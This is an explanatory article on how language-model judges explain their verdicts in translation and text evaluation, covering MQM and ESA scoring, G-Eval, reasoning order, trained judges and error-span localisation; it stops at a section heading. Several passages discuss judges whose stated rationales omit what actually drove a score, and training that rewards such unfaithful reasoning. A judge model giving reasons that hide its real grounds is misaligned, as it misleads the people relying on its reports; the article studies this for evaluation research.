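# Faithfulness of language model explanations and agreement of localised error spans with experts

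## Language models as judges and the explanations they give

A judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to score, compare or criticise texts, usually ones written by another model. Its verdict is a score, a ranking or a choice between texts. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot summarises better than the old one can have a judge compare a few thousand pairs of summaries in an afternoon, while a panel of human readers would need weeks.

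*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) notes that judges of this kind are now common in public leaderboards and internal evaluations. MT-Bench, an early example, used a strong model to grade chatbots' answers. G-Eval did something similar for summaries and dialogue, and its scores correlated well with human preferences. In translation, the turning point was GEMBA, a set of simple prompts that Kocmi and Federmann published in 2023. With those prompts and no special training, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with expert rankings of translation systems as closely as the best automatic methods of the day did. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) give the usual reasons for using model judges: they cost less than people, work faster, adapt to a new task through the prompt, and can explain their judgements. Some researchers also use models to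 annotate text that no model wrote, for instance to build a dataset. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates that use from the evaluation of model output but counts both as judging.

The ability to explain matters because a score alone is of limited use. A translator can't tell from a score of 62 what to fix, and a developer can't tell whether the verdict is sound or merely lucky or biased. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on models that score other models' answers, lists several known problems with such judges. Their verdicts shift with the order and length of the answers, and the same judge can contradict itself when run twice. The paper proposes tying verdicts to explicit, readable criteria. A person can then check the grounds for a verdict and reject it if they are bad. This only works if the verdict actually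 rests on the stated grounds, which can't be taken for granted.

Explanations come in two forms. A rationale is text in ordinary sentences that the model writes before or after its verdict. An error span is a stretch of text marked as wrong, usually with a severity, minor or major, that indicates how much the error should count. In the format that WMT (2026) prescribes for its error-marking competition, a span is one unbroken run of characters in the translation, identified by its start and end positions. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) describes small open models that produce a score, error annotations, suggested corrections and a complete corrected translation from a single prompt.

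In a rationale, a model can weigh one fault against another or point out that something is missing, but two people can give the same reason in different words, so it is hard to count how often a model's rationales match an expert's. Error spans are easy to count because a program can compare their character positions and compute a span F-score, which combines the share of the model's marks that are right with the share of the true errors it found. However, a span alone doesn't show why the marked words are wrong, and an omission has no words to mark, so annotation tools use a special tag for missing content.

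### WMT and its data

Much of the human data for error spans comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which grew out of workshops that began in 2006. It centres on shared tasks, competitions in which all entrants work on the same test data and the organisers score them in the same way. In the main task, entrants translate a set of documents and human annotators assess the results. A companion task reuses those assessments to test how closely the scores and error spans from automatic evaluators, including language model judges, match the human ones. The human annotation used in this comparison is called the gold annotation.

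*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. Annotators judge a document one segment at a time, and a segment can be anything from a sentence to several paragraphs. The 2026 evaluation task (WMT, 2026) had 21 language pairs and three main parts: marking error spans, predicting scores, and identifying segments with no errors.

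Researchers develop most automatic translation metrics on WMT benchmarks. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues point out in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that this leaves the metrics' reliability on other kinds of text unclear.

### MQM: a score computed from the errors

Most of the gold annotation follows one of two protocols. The older one, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of European Union research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. It is more a framework than a fixed procedure, with a hierarchy of error types that users trim or extend to suit their purpose. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) presents the version that translation researchers now treat as standard.

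In that version, professional translators read each segment within its document and highlight every error they find, up to five. They assign each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, typically because the meaning has changed significantly. A minor error is one the reader would notice without being misled. A neutral level, for matters of taste, carries no penalty. The translators are instructed to mark errors at a fine-grained level, so two mistranslated words in a sentence count as two errors.

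A formula then turns the marks into a score:

$$\text{MQM score} = 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 1\,n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{punct}}$$

Here $n_{\text{major}}$ is the number of major errors, $n_{\text{punct}}$ the number of minor punctuation errors, and $n_{\text{minor}}$ the number of all other minor errors. The score is a penalty, so 0 is perfect. A segment too garbled to identify separate errors gets a fixed score of 25, the same as five major errors. Many papers negate the score so that higher is better.

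Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for a major error by experiment. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and kept the value that gave the best balance between a stable ranking of translation systems and the power to tell those systems apart. They therefore chose the weight for ranking systems over many segments and did not derive it from a theory of how much worse a major error is. Nobody showed that 5 is the right weight for a major error in any particular sentence.

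The evaluation method greatly affected the rankings. Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-annotate translations from the 2020 WMT competition using MQM. In English to German, the official scores had ranked one of the three human translations last of ten entries, below every machine translation. The MQM scores ranked all three human translations at the top.

### ESA: a score the annotator gives

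MQM needs specially trained annotators, who can cost twice as much as ordinary translators, and choosing a category for every error takes time. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter protocol of the same name (ESA). Annotators still highlight errors and label each one minor or major, but they skip the categories. They then score the whole segment on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider is labelled at 0 (no meaning preserved), 33 (some meaning preserved), 66 (most meaning preserved, with few grammar mistakes) and 100 (perfect translation).

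In a comparison on English to German, the typical ESA annotator needed 34 seconds per segment and the typical MQM annotator needed 49. Both protocols ranked the translation systems about equally well. The comparison covers only one language pair, but the time saved is large enough to explain why WMT moved most of its annotation to ESA. In 2025, 14 of the 16 language pairs used ESA and two used MQM.

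For anyone interested in explanations, the difference in how MQM and ESA produce scores matters more than the more visible difference, ESA's lack of error categories. MQM calculates the score from the marked error spans, while ESA annotators can see the errors they marked but assign the score separately, with no rule connecting the two.

Kocmi and colleagues had two reasons for this. The first is that the MQM formula adds up errors without adjusting for the length of the text, so repeating a passage with two major errors raises the penalty from 10 to 20 although the translation is no worse. The second is that an annotator may have to mark one mistake in several places. In one of their examples, a German translation uses the verb for entering data where the source means entering a place. The two verbs take different auxiliaries in German, so the annotator marks two words for a single wrong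 choice. A person can allow for both problems when setting the slider.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) changed the protocol again by having annotators mark and score several translations of the same document side by side, on a scale with steps of five points. With three translations on the screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and annotators agreed with one another somewhat better. WMT adopted this contrastive form for its 2026 gold annotation, in which annotators still choose the score themselves.

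### A worked example

Lavie and colleagues illustrate the 2025 tasks with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano." and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" A correct translation would be "We don't speak Italian."

The language is wrong, the Italian verb means "we speak" instead of "I speak", and an exclamation mark has replaced the full stop. The table gives one reasonable annotation, with illustrative severities. Positions are counted in characters from zero, and the end position is just past the last marked character.

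| Marked text | Start–end | What is wrong | Severity | MQM weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–1 | should be "We" | minor | 1 |
| Spanish | 14–21 | should be "Italian" | major | 5 |
| ! | 21–22 | should be a full stop | minor (punctuation) | 0.1 |

The MQM score is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. An annotator who thinks it matters whether one person or a group is speaking would call the first error major, which would raise the total penalty to 10.1 with the same words marked.

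A rationale for the same verdict might read: "The translation is poor because it changes Italian to Spanish and turns a statement about a group into one about a single person."

In their illustration, Lavie and colleagues give this translation a score of 25% on the ESA scale. That seems fair for a four-word sentence whose main point is false. The usual way of counting errors gives a much higher score. WMT's 2026 rules include a formula for converting spans into a score out of 100, which subtracts 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. It gives 85 for the three spans in the table. The formula suits long segments, where one major error leaves most of the text intact. Here the error changes nearly the whole message, and a human rater setting the score on a slider can take that into account.

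### Two questions about an explanation

Suppose a judge gives this translation 25 out of 100, marks the three spans in the table and writes the rationale above. The explanation may match what an expert would say, and it may also be faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the verdict. A translator who wants to repair the text only needs the explanation to match an expert's, while a developer who wants to find out whether the judge is biased needs it to be faithful.

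An explanation can be correct without being faithful to how the judge reached its score. Suppose the prompt in the example also contained a note saying that a free phone app had made the translation, and that the judge gives the sentence 25 with the note and 70 without it. The rationale about Spanish and Italian is still correct, and any expert would agree with it, but it does not mention the note, which caused much of the low score.

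A faithful explanation can also disagree with an expert's. Suppose a judge marks only the exclamation mark, and its explanation for the score of 25 is that the translation sounds angry. Replacing the exclamation mark with a full stop raises the score to 95, while correcting "Spanish" to "Italian" leaves it at 25. The explanation accurately reports what drove the score, but an expert would reject it because it omits the error that makes the sentence false.

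Answering the first question requires an expert, or a gold annotation in place of one. The second requires an experiment on the judge, because readers cannot tell from a rationale's text alone whether it left something out, as the one that omitted the phone app did.

MQM does not settle the second question. If a program computes the score from the spans, the spans fully account for the score, since 6.1 is the sum of 5, 1 and 0.1. But they don't explain why the model marked those words or why it called one of them major. A note about a phone app could have turned "I" from a minor error into a major one, and the score would still be the sum of the penalties.

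## Asking a judge for reasons in words

People usually get a rationale by asking for one in the judge's prompt, which also sets whether the rationale comes before or after the verdict. The order matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the text already written. If the judge in the phone app example writes "25" and then the sentence about Spanish and Italian, the sentence cannot have caused the 25.

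The "Score-then-Reason" prompt in *BoRP* (2026) instructs the model to formulate a one-sentence rationale and then assign a score from 1 to 5 based on it. But the required output is a single line that starts with the score, so a model that writes nothing before that line can't write the rationale before the score.

A rationale written after the verdict may still be faithful, since the same features of the text can produce both. If the rationale comes first, it could have influenced the verdict, but only an experiment can show whether it did. Many current models also write a chain of thought before their visible answer. If that chain already contains the verdict, the visible rationale comes after the verdict even when the prompt puts the rationale first.

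### G-Eval and its weighted score

G-Eval is an early judge with a chain of thought that readers can easily mistake for a rationale. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, describe a procedure that goes like this for news summaries:

1. A prompt describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The line "Evaluation Steps:" at the end of the prompt makes the model write its own instructions: find the article's main points, compare the summary with them, assign a score.
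3. A second prompt combines the task, the criterion and these steps with an actual article and summary, and ends in a form marked "scores ONLY".
4. The model fills in a number, and a program averages the possible numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the possible scores and $p(s_i)$ is the probability of each, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

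Suppose the model gives probability 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. The weighted score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1, while the most likely single answer is 4. Liu and colleagues added the weighting because models tend to repeat one digit and rarely write decimals, so many texts of different quality get the same score. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they sampled 20 answers and used the frequencies as probabilities, so that four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s would also give 4.1.

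G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings in SummEval, a set of news summaries. The correlation was 0.500 without the evaluation steps and 0.502 without the weighting. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the weighting helped more, raising the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

In G-Eval, the model writes the evaluation steps before it sees any article or summary. The steps can influence every score, but they don't describe what is wrong with a particular summary, so G-Eval gives no rationale for an individual verdict. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same probability-weighted scoring on a scale from 0 to 100, where a 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40 give a score of 34. Adding a rationale to a weighted score is awkward because the model never outputs the average itself. If the average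 is 4.1, a rationale that accompanies a sampled 4 explains the 4.

### Reasons before the score or after it

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared several ways of asking ChatGPT for a rating. For each text they sampled 20 responses and averaged the ratings. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between these averages and human ratings on SummEval, using prompts without G-Eval's evaluation steps.

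| What the prompt asks for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| A rating, in any form | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

An analysis can improve the rating that follows it. More surprisingly, the rating also improves in the third row, where the explanation comes too late to affect it. Chiang and Lee suggest that requiring an explanation in the prompt leads the model to give ratings that are easy to explain, and that these tend to be the ratings people give.

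The second row suggests that part of the gain comes from the wording of the prompt, which can evidently change the rating even when the model writes no reasons. When the prompt left the form of the answer open, ChatGPT mostly replied with only a number, as it did under "score only", yet three of the four correlations rose sharply. For consistency and fluency, the open prompt did at least as well as the one that required an explanation after the score.

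Chiang and Lee compared asking a judge to explain before scoring with asking it to explain afterwards. They found neither order clearly better and recommended always asking for an explanation. They tested one model, now old, on summaries and dialogue replies.

### Scores criterion by criterion

A judge can also work through a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and give a verdict and a short critique for each. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, combine the verdicts as follows:

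$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if not. For example, a medical answer might be judged on three criteria: whether it names the right drug (weight 5), gives the dose (3) and warns of interactions (2). An answer that names the drug and warns of interactions but omits the dose scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A criterion can also describe a fault and carry a negative weight. If the same answer also recommends a dangerous drug combination, a fault with weight −4, its score drops to (7 − 4)/10 = 0.3.

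If the judge handles each criterion in a separate call, a critique can influence only the verdict on its own criterion, and only if the judge writes it before that verdict. In a single call covering all the criteria, what the judge writes about the drug can also affect its verdict on the dose. The formula then computes the total from the verdicts. As with MQM, the verdicts fully account for the total, but each one still needs an explanation.

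Zhang and colleagues tested both orders of verdict and critique with two fairly small judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, on medical and scientific questions. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. When the judges' verdicts were used to train other models, verdict-first judges produced the best result in 12 of 16 comparisons, although many of the margins were tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. The results are limited evidence about agreement with people, because the gold labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models.

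Another model also checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques passed more often when they were written after the verdict than before it. We would expect this if the model fits its critique to a verdict it has already given, so a high pass rate is not evidence that the critique states the real reasons for the verdict.

### Judges trained to reason

Researchers also train judges to write a chain of thought before the verdict. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

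Training the judge requires pairs of answers with a known winner, and Whitehouse and colleagues produced 22,000 of them without human annotators. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the request. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer had a wrong result. The judge reads a pair, writes out its reasoning and names the better answer. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. A stricter variant gives the reward only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

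The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same pair. If five of eight attempts pick the right answer, the update makes the text of all five more likely, including the thoughts. In one of them, the thoughts may be about accuracy even though the model picked the answer because it was longer. That attempt gets the same reward as one that found a real mistake.

This reward favours thoughts that help the judge reach the right verdict, and J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the candidates against it. The reward does not directly favour a faithful rationale. It creates some indirect pressure towards thoughts that contribute to the verdict, but those thoughts can still omit something else that influenced it.

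*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had earlier introduced EvalPlanner, a judge that writes a plan for the evaluation and then carries it out. It used the same synthetic data as J1 but was trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of reasoning texts with one marked as preferable. On PPE, a benchmark that mixes human preferences with tasks that have checkable answers, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 69.6% and the EvalPlanner of the same size scored 67.9%.

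Some newer systems also reward the rationale. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split human experts' rationales into separate points, then counted how many appeared in a judge's list of reasons. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human point, so a single vague complaint could not count for several.

In one example, two chatbot answers offer adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second answer because the first omitted the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit. The expert also noted that the second left out a required phrase. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3 matched three of the expert's four points, but o3-mini matched none and instead praised the answer's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters". On average, the best of the 19 models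 tested matched only about 40% of the experts' points.

Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with a reward that multiplies the two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

A correct verdict with no matching reasons receives no reward. Training with this reward raised the share of recovered human points from 25% to 37%, whereas training on the verdict alone had lowered it. It also improved verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, by 7 percentage points over verdict-only training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also supervises the rationale, and uses the term "spurious correctness" for correct verdicts whose rationales don't match the reference.

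Both methods reward agreement with a reference rationale, which makes the explanations more like an expert's. They don't directly reward faithfulness.

### Does reasoning first make verdicts more accurate?

The broadest comparison with human judgements found no reliable gain from asking models to reason first. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets, then retested nine of them with a prompt to think step by step. With that prompt, GPT-4o's agreement with people on a set of deliberately misleading answers rose from 0.58 to 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On recipe quality, its rank correlation with people fell from 0.78 to 0.67. For English to German translations from WMT 2023, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.14 to 0.16 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

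Reasoning can make the weighted score less useful. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that a chain of thought narrows the spread of probabilities over the possible scores. When GPT-4o rated single answers on the RewardBench benchmark, the average standard deviation, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without a chain of thought and 0.039 with one. Once the model has written that a text is good but not excellent, it puts nearly all the probability on 4. The probabilities in the earlier example might change from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, and the weighted score would then add nothing to the plain 4.

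With weighted scores, judges did better without a chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. Removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on single answers from 72.7% to 79.3%. But when the judges chose directly between two answers, the smaller models mostly needed the chain of thought, and Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% without it.

This seems to contradict Chiang and Lee, who got better scores from ChatGPT when it analysed first. Different sampling methods probably explain part of the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues generated one chain of thought per verdict and read the probabilities after it, so the probabilities no longer reflected any doubt that the chain had already settled. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 responses, each with its own analysis, and different analyses can lead to different scores. Consistent with this, averaging J1's scores over several chains of thought produced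 fewer ties and more correct verdicts.

Results are more favourable for models with built-in reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning on and off. In the largest, a 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points and used 1.8 times the computation. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8% on the difficult chat questions, but only from 84.2% to 87.7% on safety, where a detailed rubric without reasoning reached 95.3%. The smallest model stayed below 50% on both difficult chat and safety, even with reasoning on.

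A coin toss between two answers already scores 50%, so such percentages need some care. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that correcting for chance cut the agreement figures of 21 judges by 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench. Here the correction makes the gain look larger, because 60.1% is only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while 78.8% is nearly three fifths.

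Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, help explain why results vary so much with the task. They also switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models, on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions, the gains were small and sometimes negative. In the cases they examined, reasoning was redundant when the better answer was obvious and harmful when it introduced irrelevant considerations.

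Bavaresco and colleagues included many tasks that require no calculation, such as judging whether a reply is engaging, and they used older models that were only told to think step by step. Both differences would shrink the benefit, though no study here varies them separately.

The newest studies mostly compare amounts of reasoning. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 200 proofs with about 2,400 tokens of reasoning each and then with about 10,400. Ten decisions changed, but the changes cancelled out, so agreement with the reference grades was 0.840 both times. For GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.84. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge of AI-written clinical notes scored 0.546 without reasoning and 0.669 with a large reasoning budget on the same prompt. *Examining Reasoning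 LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports better agreement with more reasoning, but its gold standard is a stronger model's verdicts.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses human labels to evaluate judges of programs that operate a computer. GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting scored 97.0% at identifying the subgoals of a task, while people scored 98.4%. Some models did better with no reasoning than with a little. More reasoning generally made the judges worse at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible, because they came to overestimate what was possible.

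## Asking a judge to mark errors in a text

A model can mark errors in a translation either by tagging tokens or by generating text. A tagger labels every token as correct or wrong, so the location of each error is explicit, but it needs many annotated translations for training. A generative model such as GPT-4 writes a list of the errors it finds. It can work from a prompt alone and can give a reason for each error, but a program then has to match each listed error to words in the translation.

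### Labelling every token

*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) presents a tagger that newer studies still use as a baseline. The tagger takes the translation together with the source text, a human reference translation or both, and labels each token OK, minor, major or critical. A program then joins neighbouring error tokens into one span and gives it the most severe of their labels.

Suppose the tagger labels "I" as a minor error, "Spanish" as major and the exclamation mark as minor in "I don't speak Spanish!". The last two touch, so the program joins them into a single major error, "Spanish!". Unlike a human annotator, this method can't mark a wrong word and the wrong punctuation right after it as separate errors.

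The spans give a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{span score} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{25}$$

If the penalties add up to 25 or more, the score is 0. One minor and one major error give 1 − 6/25 = 0.76. xCOMET also predicts the quality directly, once from the source, once from the reference and once from both. Its final score is a weighted average in which the span score counts for only two ninths. If the three direct predictions in this example were each 0.40, the final score would be 0.48, and the marked errors would explain only a small part of it.

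Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET on about a million translations with overall human scores and 176,000 with MQM annotations. Critical errors are rare in such data, so they added artificial ones, for instance by replacing a translation with a random sentence.

### Writing out a list of errors

In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) prompted GPT-4 to mark error spans without further training. The prompt contains the source, the translation, a list of error categories, definitions of three severities and three worked examples. In one example, the German translation of a customer service message ends in the stray English word "involvement". The example's answer lists that word as a major mistranslation, "the account holder" as a major omission, "wäre" as a minor grammar error and "dir" as a minor register error.

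*The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) introduced AutoMQM, which did much the same with Google's PaLM-2 models and computed the score from the errors using MQM weights. Its prompt has the model write each error on one line as a span, a category and a severity, and *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) reuses that prompt. AutoMQM took its examples from annotated data in the languages under test, which limited its evaluation to two language pairs. Kocmi and Federmann therefore used the same three examples for every pair. *MQM-APE* (2024) builds on their prompt and adds automatic correction of the translation.

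Newer prompts mostly ask for JSON, a format that programs can read easily. For the Italian sentence from the worked example, the output might look like this:

```json
{"errors": [
  {"span": "I", "category": "accuracy/mistranslation",
   "severity": "minor", "explanation": "The source says 'we'."},
  {"span": "Spanish", "category": "accuracy/mistranslation",
   "severity": "major", "explanation": "The source says 'Italian'."},
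  {"span": "!", "category": "fluency/punctuation",
   "severity": "minor", "explanation": "The source ends in a full stop."}
]}
```

*Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) added explanations of this kind to the GEMBA-MQM prompt, so that each span comes with a short rationale. For an omission, the span is empty and the explanation gives the missing phrase.

The categories in the prompt affect which errors the model reports. An early version of GEMBA-MQM included "locale convention", a category for errors such as wrong date or currency formats. GPT-3.5 put 32% of the errors it reported in that category. Kocmi and Federmann give an example where it flagged the word "Euros" in a correct translation from Czech. When they removed the category from the prompt, the model reported about half of these errors under other categories and no longer reported the rest. It had apparently reported many of them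 only because the prompt listed the category.

Generative models can also learn from annotated data. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained GemSpanEval, a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, to list the MQM errors in a translation as JSON. They measured the character overlap between its marked errors and the gold annotation on three language pairs from WMT 2024. GemSpanEval averaged an F-score of 20.3, and the largest version of xCOMET averaged 20.5. On Japanese to Chinese, Gemma 3 without any training on errors beat both with 28.4. Juraska and colleagues think this is because annotators' habits vary so much between years and languages. A model trained on one group's annotations may learn habits that the next group doesn't share.

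### Finding the marked words in the text

To compare the errors a model marks with those an expert marks, a program needs the start and end positions of each span. Almaghout and colleagues at Apple asked four models for these positions and for the marked text itself. For every model, the text at the reported positions did not match the quoted text in at least 80% of spans.

Tokens vary in length, so models cannot directly count characters, and many of the translations in the Apple study were well over 100 words long. A comparison based on the reported positions would have made the models look much worse at finding errors than they are.

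An example from Juraska and colleagues shows why the problem is hard to avoid. A German review of a lamp begins "Die Lichter sind dimmbar" ("The lights are dimmable") and ends with this sentence:

> Ich sehe diese Funktion als nützlich im Büro mit Zimmerpflanzen oder im Urlaub.

The error is the "im" before "Büro". The table lists four ways in which a model could point to it.

| Method | What the model writes | What can go wrong |
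|---|---|---|
| Positions | 186–188 | The model miscounts |
| Quoted text | "im" | The same letters occur elsewhere |
| Quote with context | "im" in "nützlich im Büro" | The model misquotes the context |
| Inline tags | The whole translation, with tags around "im" | The model changes something while copying |

Almaghout and colleagues determined error positions by searching the translation for the quoted text and taking the first match. In the lamp review, a search for "im" stops inside "dimmbar", at characters 18 to 20. The letters also occur in "Timer" and "Zimmerpflanzen". Restricting the search to whole words would exclude these three matches but leave two uses of the word "im". It would also miss errors that are only part of a word, such as a wrong ending.

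The worked example in the GEMBA-MQM prompt has the same defect. The word "wäre" occurs twice in the German translation, and the sample answer doesn't indicate which occurrence is wrong.

In the English to German MQM data from WMT 2024, 21% of the error spans contained text that occurred more than once. Juraska and colleagues trained GemSpanEval to add context to these spans, extending the quote by one word on each side until it was unique. For Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, they extended it by one character at a time. The added context raised the F-score by only 0.08 points. Repeated spans are mostly short words and punctuation marks, and the F-score counts characters, so misplacing one barely changes it. A translator who has to correct every marked error would notice the difference more, because without the context, about one error in five could be marked in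 the wrong place.

Quoting a span with its context only helps to locate it if the model copies the context correctly. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, tested this on six datasets, including one of translation errors. When models quoted each span with its context, 8.5% of the spans could not be placed because the quoted context did not occur in the text. Inline tags did worse. The models altered the text in 34.6% of the outputs, and Štulc and Drchal discarded all the spans in those outputs.

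Their remedy, constrained tagging, makes miscopying impossible. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program normally picks from all of them. In constrained tagging, the program can pick only tokens that continue the original text exactly or form part of a valid tag. After "nützlich", the model can go on to "im" or open a tag, but it can't change "im" to "in". Tags may open and close in the middle of a word, where 22% of the translation errors in their data start or end. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the restriction begins only after it.

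Of 255,312 outputs under this restriction, 56 failed because the model reached its length limit or never finished its chain of thought. In the others, the position of every span was certain.

Constrained tagging did not make the models much better at choosing which words to mark. On the translation errors, it was on average about as accurate as quoting with context. Gemma 4 31B, the best model on this dataset, had an F-score of 13.9 with ordinary tags and 14.0 with constrained tags. These scores require the correct severity. Without that requirement, the score with constrained tags was 34.0. The models labelled 71.8% of the minor errors as major.

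Constrained tagging also requires the model's probabilities at every step, and a commercial chat service that returns only text doesn't provide them. With such a service, a quote with context is usually the practical choice.

### Dividing the work and choosing the criteria

A typical prompt covers every kind of error at once. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, instead ran GPT-4.1-mini over each translation in three passes. In the accuracy pass, the model compares a segment with its source. In the fluency pass, it sees only the translated segment, because the source might lead it to consider meaning. In the consistency pass, it reads the whole translated document, also without the source, and looks for names and terms that change from one place to another.

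In their example, a Czech article describes a workshop that made files, the metalworking tool. The German translation calls it a "Bürstenfabrik" (brush factory) in the title and a "Schleiferei" (grinding shop) in the text. Either word looks fine in its own segment, but the consistency pass caught the conflict. The accuracy pass missed that both words are also mistranslations. An expert would agree that there is an error here but would attribute it to mistranslation, which is more serious than inconsistency.

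The consistency pass changed about 10% of the segment scores and hardly affected the ranking of the translation systems. Kim and colleagues think the model loses track of recurring terms in long documents. They couldn't check whether three passes agree with experts better than one, because the human annotations for the 2026 test set were not yet out.

FACET also has the model write a short reason after each span. GPT-4.1-mini produces no chain of thought before its answer, so these reasons are comparable to a rationale written after a score.

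Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, vary the criteria from one translation to the next. MQM has seven main categories in their version, each with many subtypes, and small trained classifiers decide which of them to put in the judge's prompt:

1. One classifier selects up to three main categories that look useful for the translation.
2. Another predicts whether the translation is free of errors, in which case the process stops.
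3. Otherwise, the judge looks for errors with a short list of subtypes.
4. If a further classifier predicts that the short list is not enough, the judge tries again with a longer one.

To train the category classifier, Xu and colleagues ran the judge with each category in turn and recorded how closely its marks matched human marks. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on Chinese-to-English translation, counted in words.

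| Criteria in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed criteria | 18.2 | 53.6 | 27.2 |
| Short list for every translation | 14.8 | 65.6 | 24.2 |
| Full list for every translation | 10.9 | 76.5 | 19.1 |
| Chosen for each translation | 22.3 | 69.8 | 33.8 |

With a longer list of criteria, the judge found more of the real errors but also marked many more correct words. Both fixed lists gave a lower F-score than no list. One translation in the test data turns the cultural backgrounds of China and the West into "the cultural context of the Midwest". Without criteria, the judge found 11% of the wrong words in this sentence. With the full list, it found all of them, but fewer than a third of the words it marked were errors. It did best with a medium list, finding 78% of the wrong words, and 88% of its marks were correct.

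The list also largely determined how the judge classified errors. In one check, 1,758 of its 1,773 category labels came from the criteria in the prompt. A label such as "terminology" therefore depends partly on which categories the prompt listed, as with GEMBA-MQM's locale category.

### Instructions, examples and merged results

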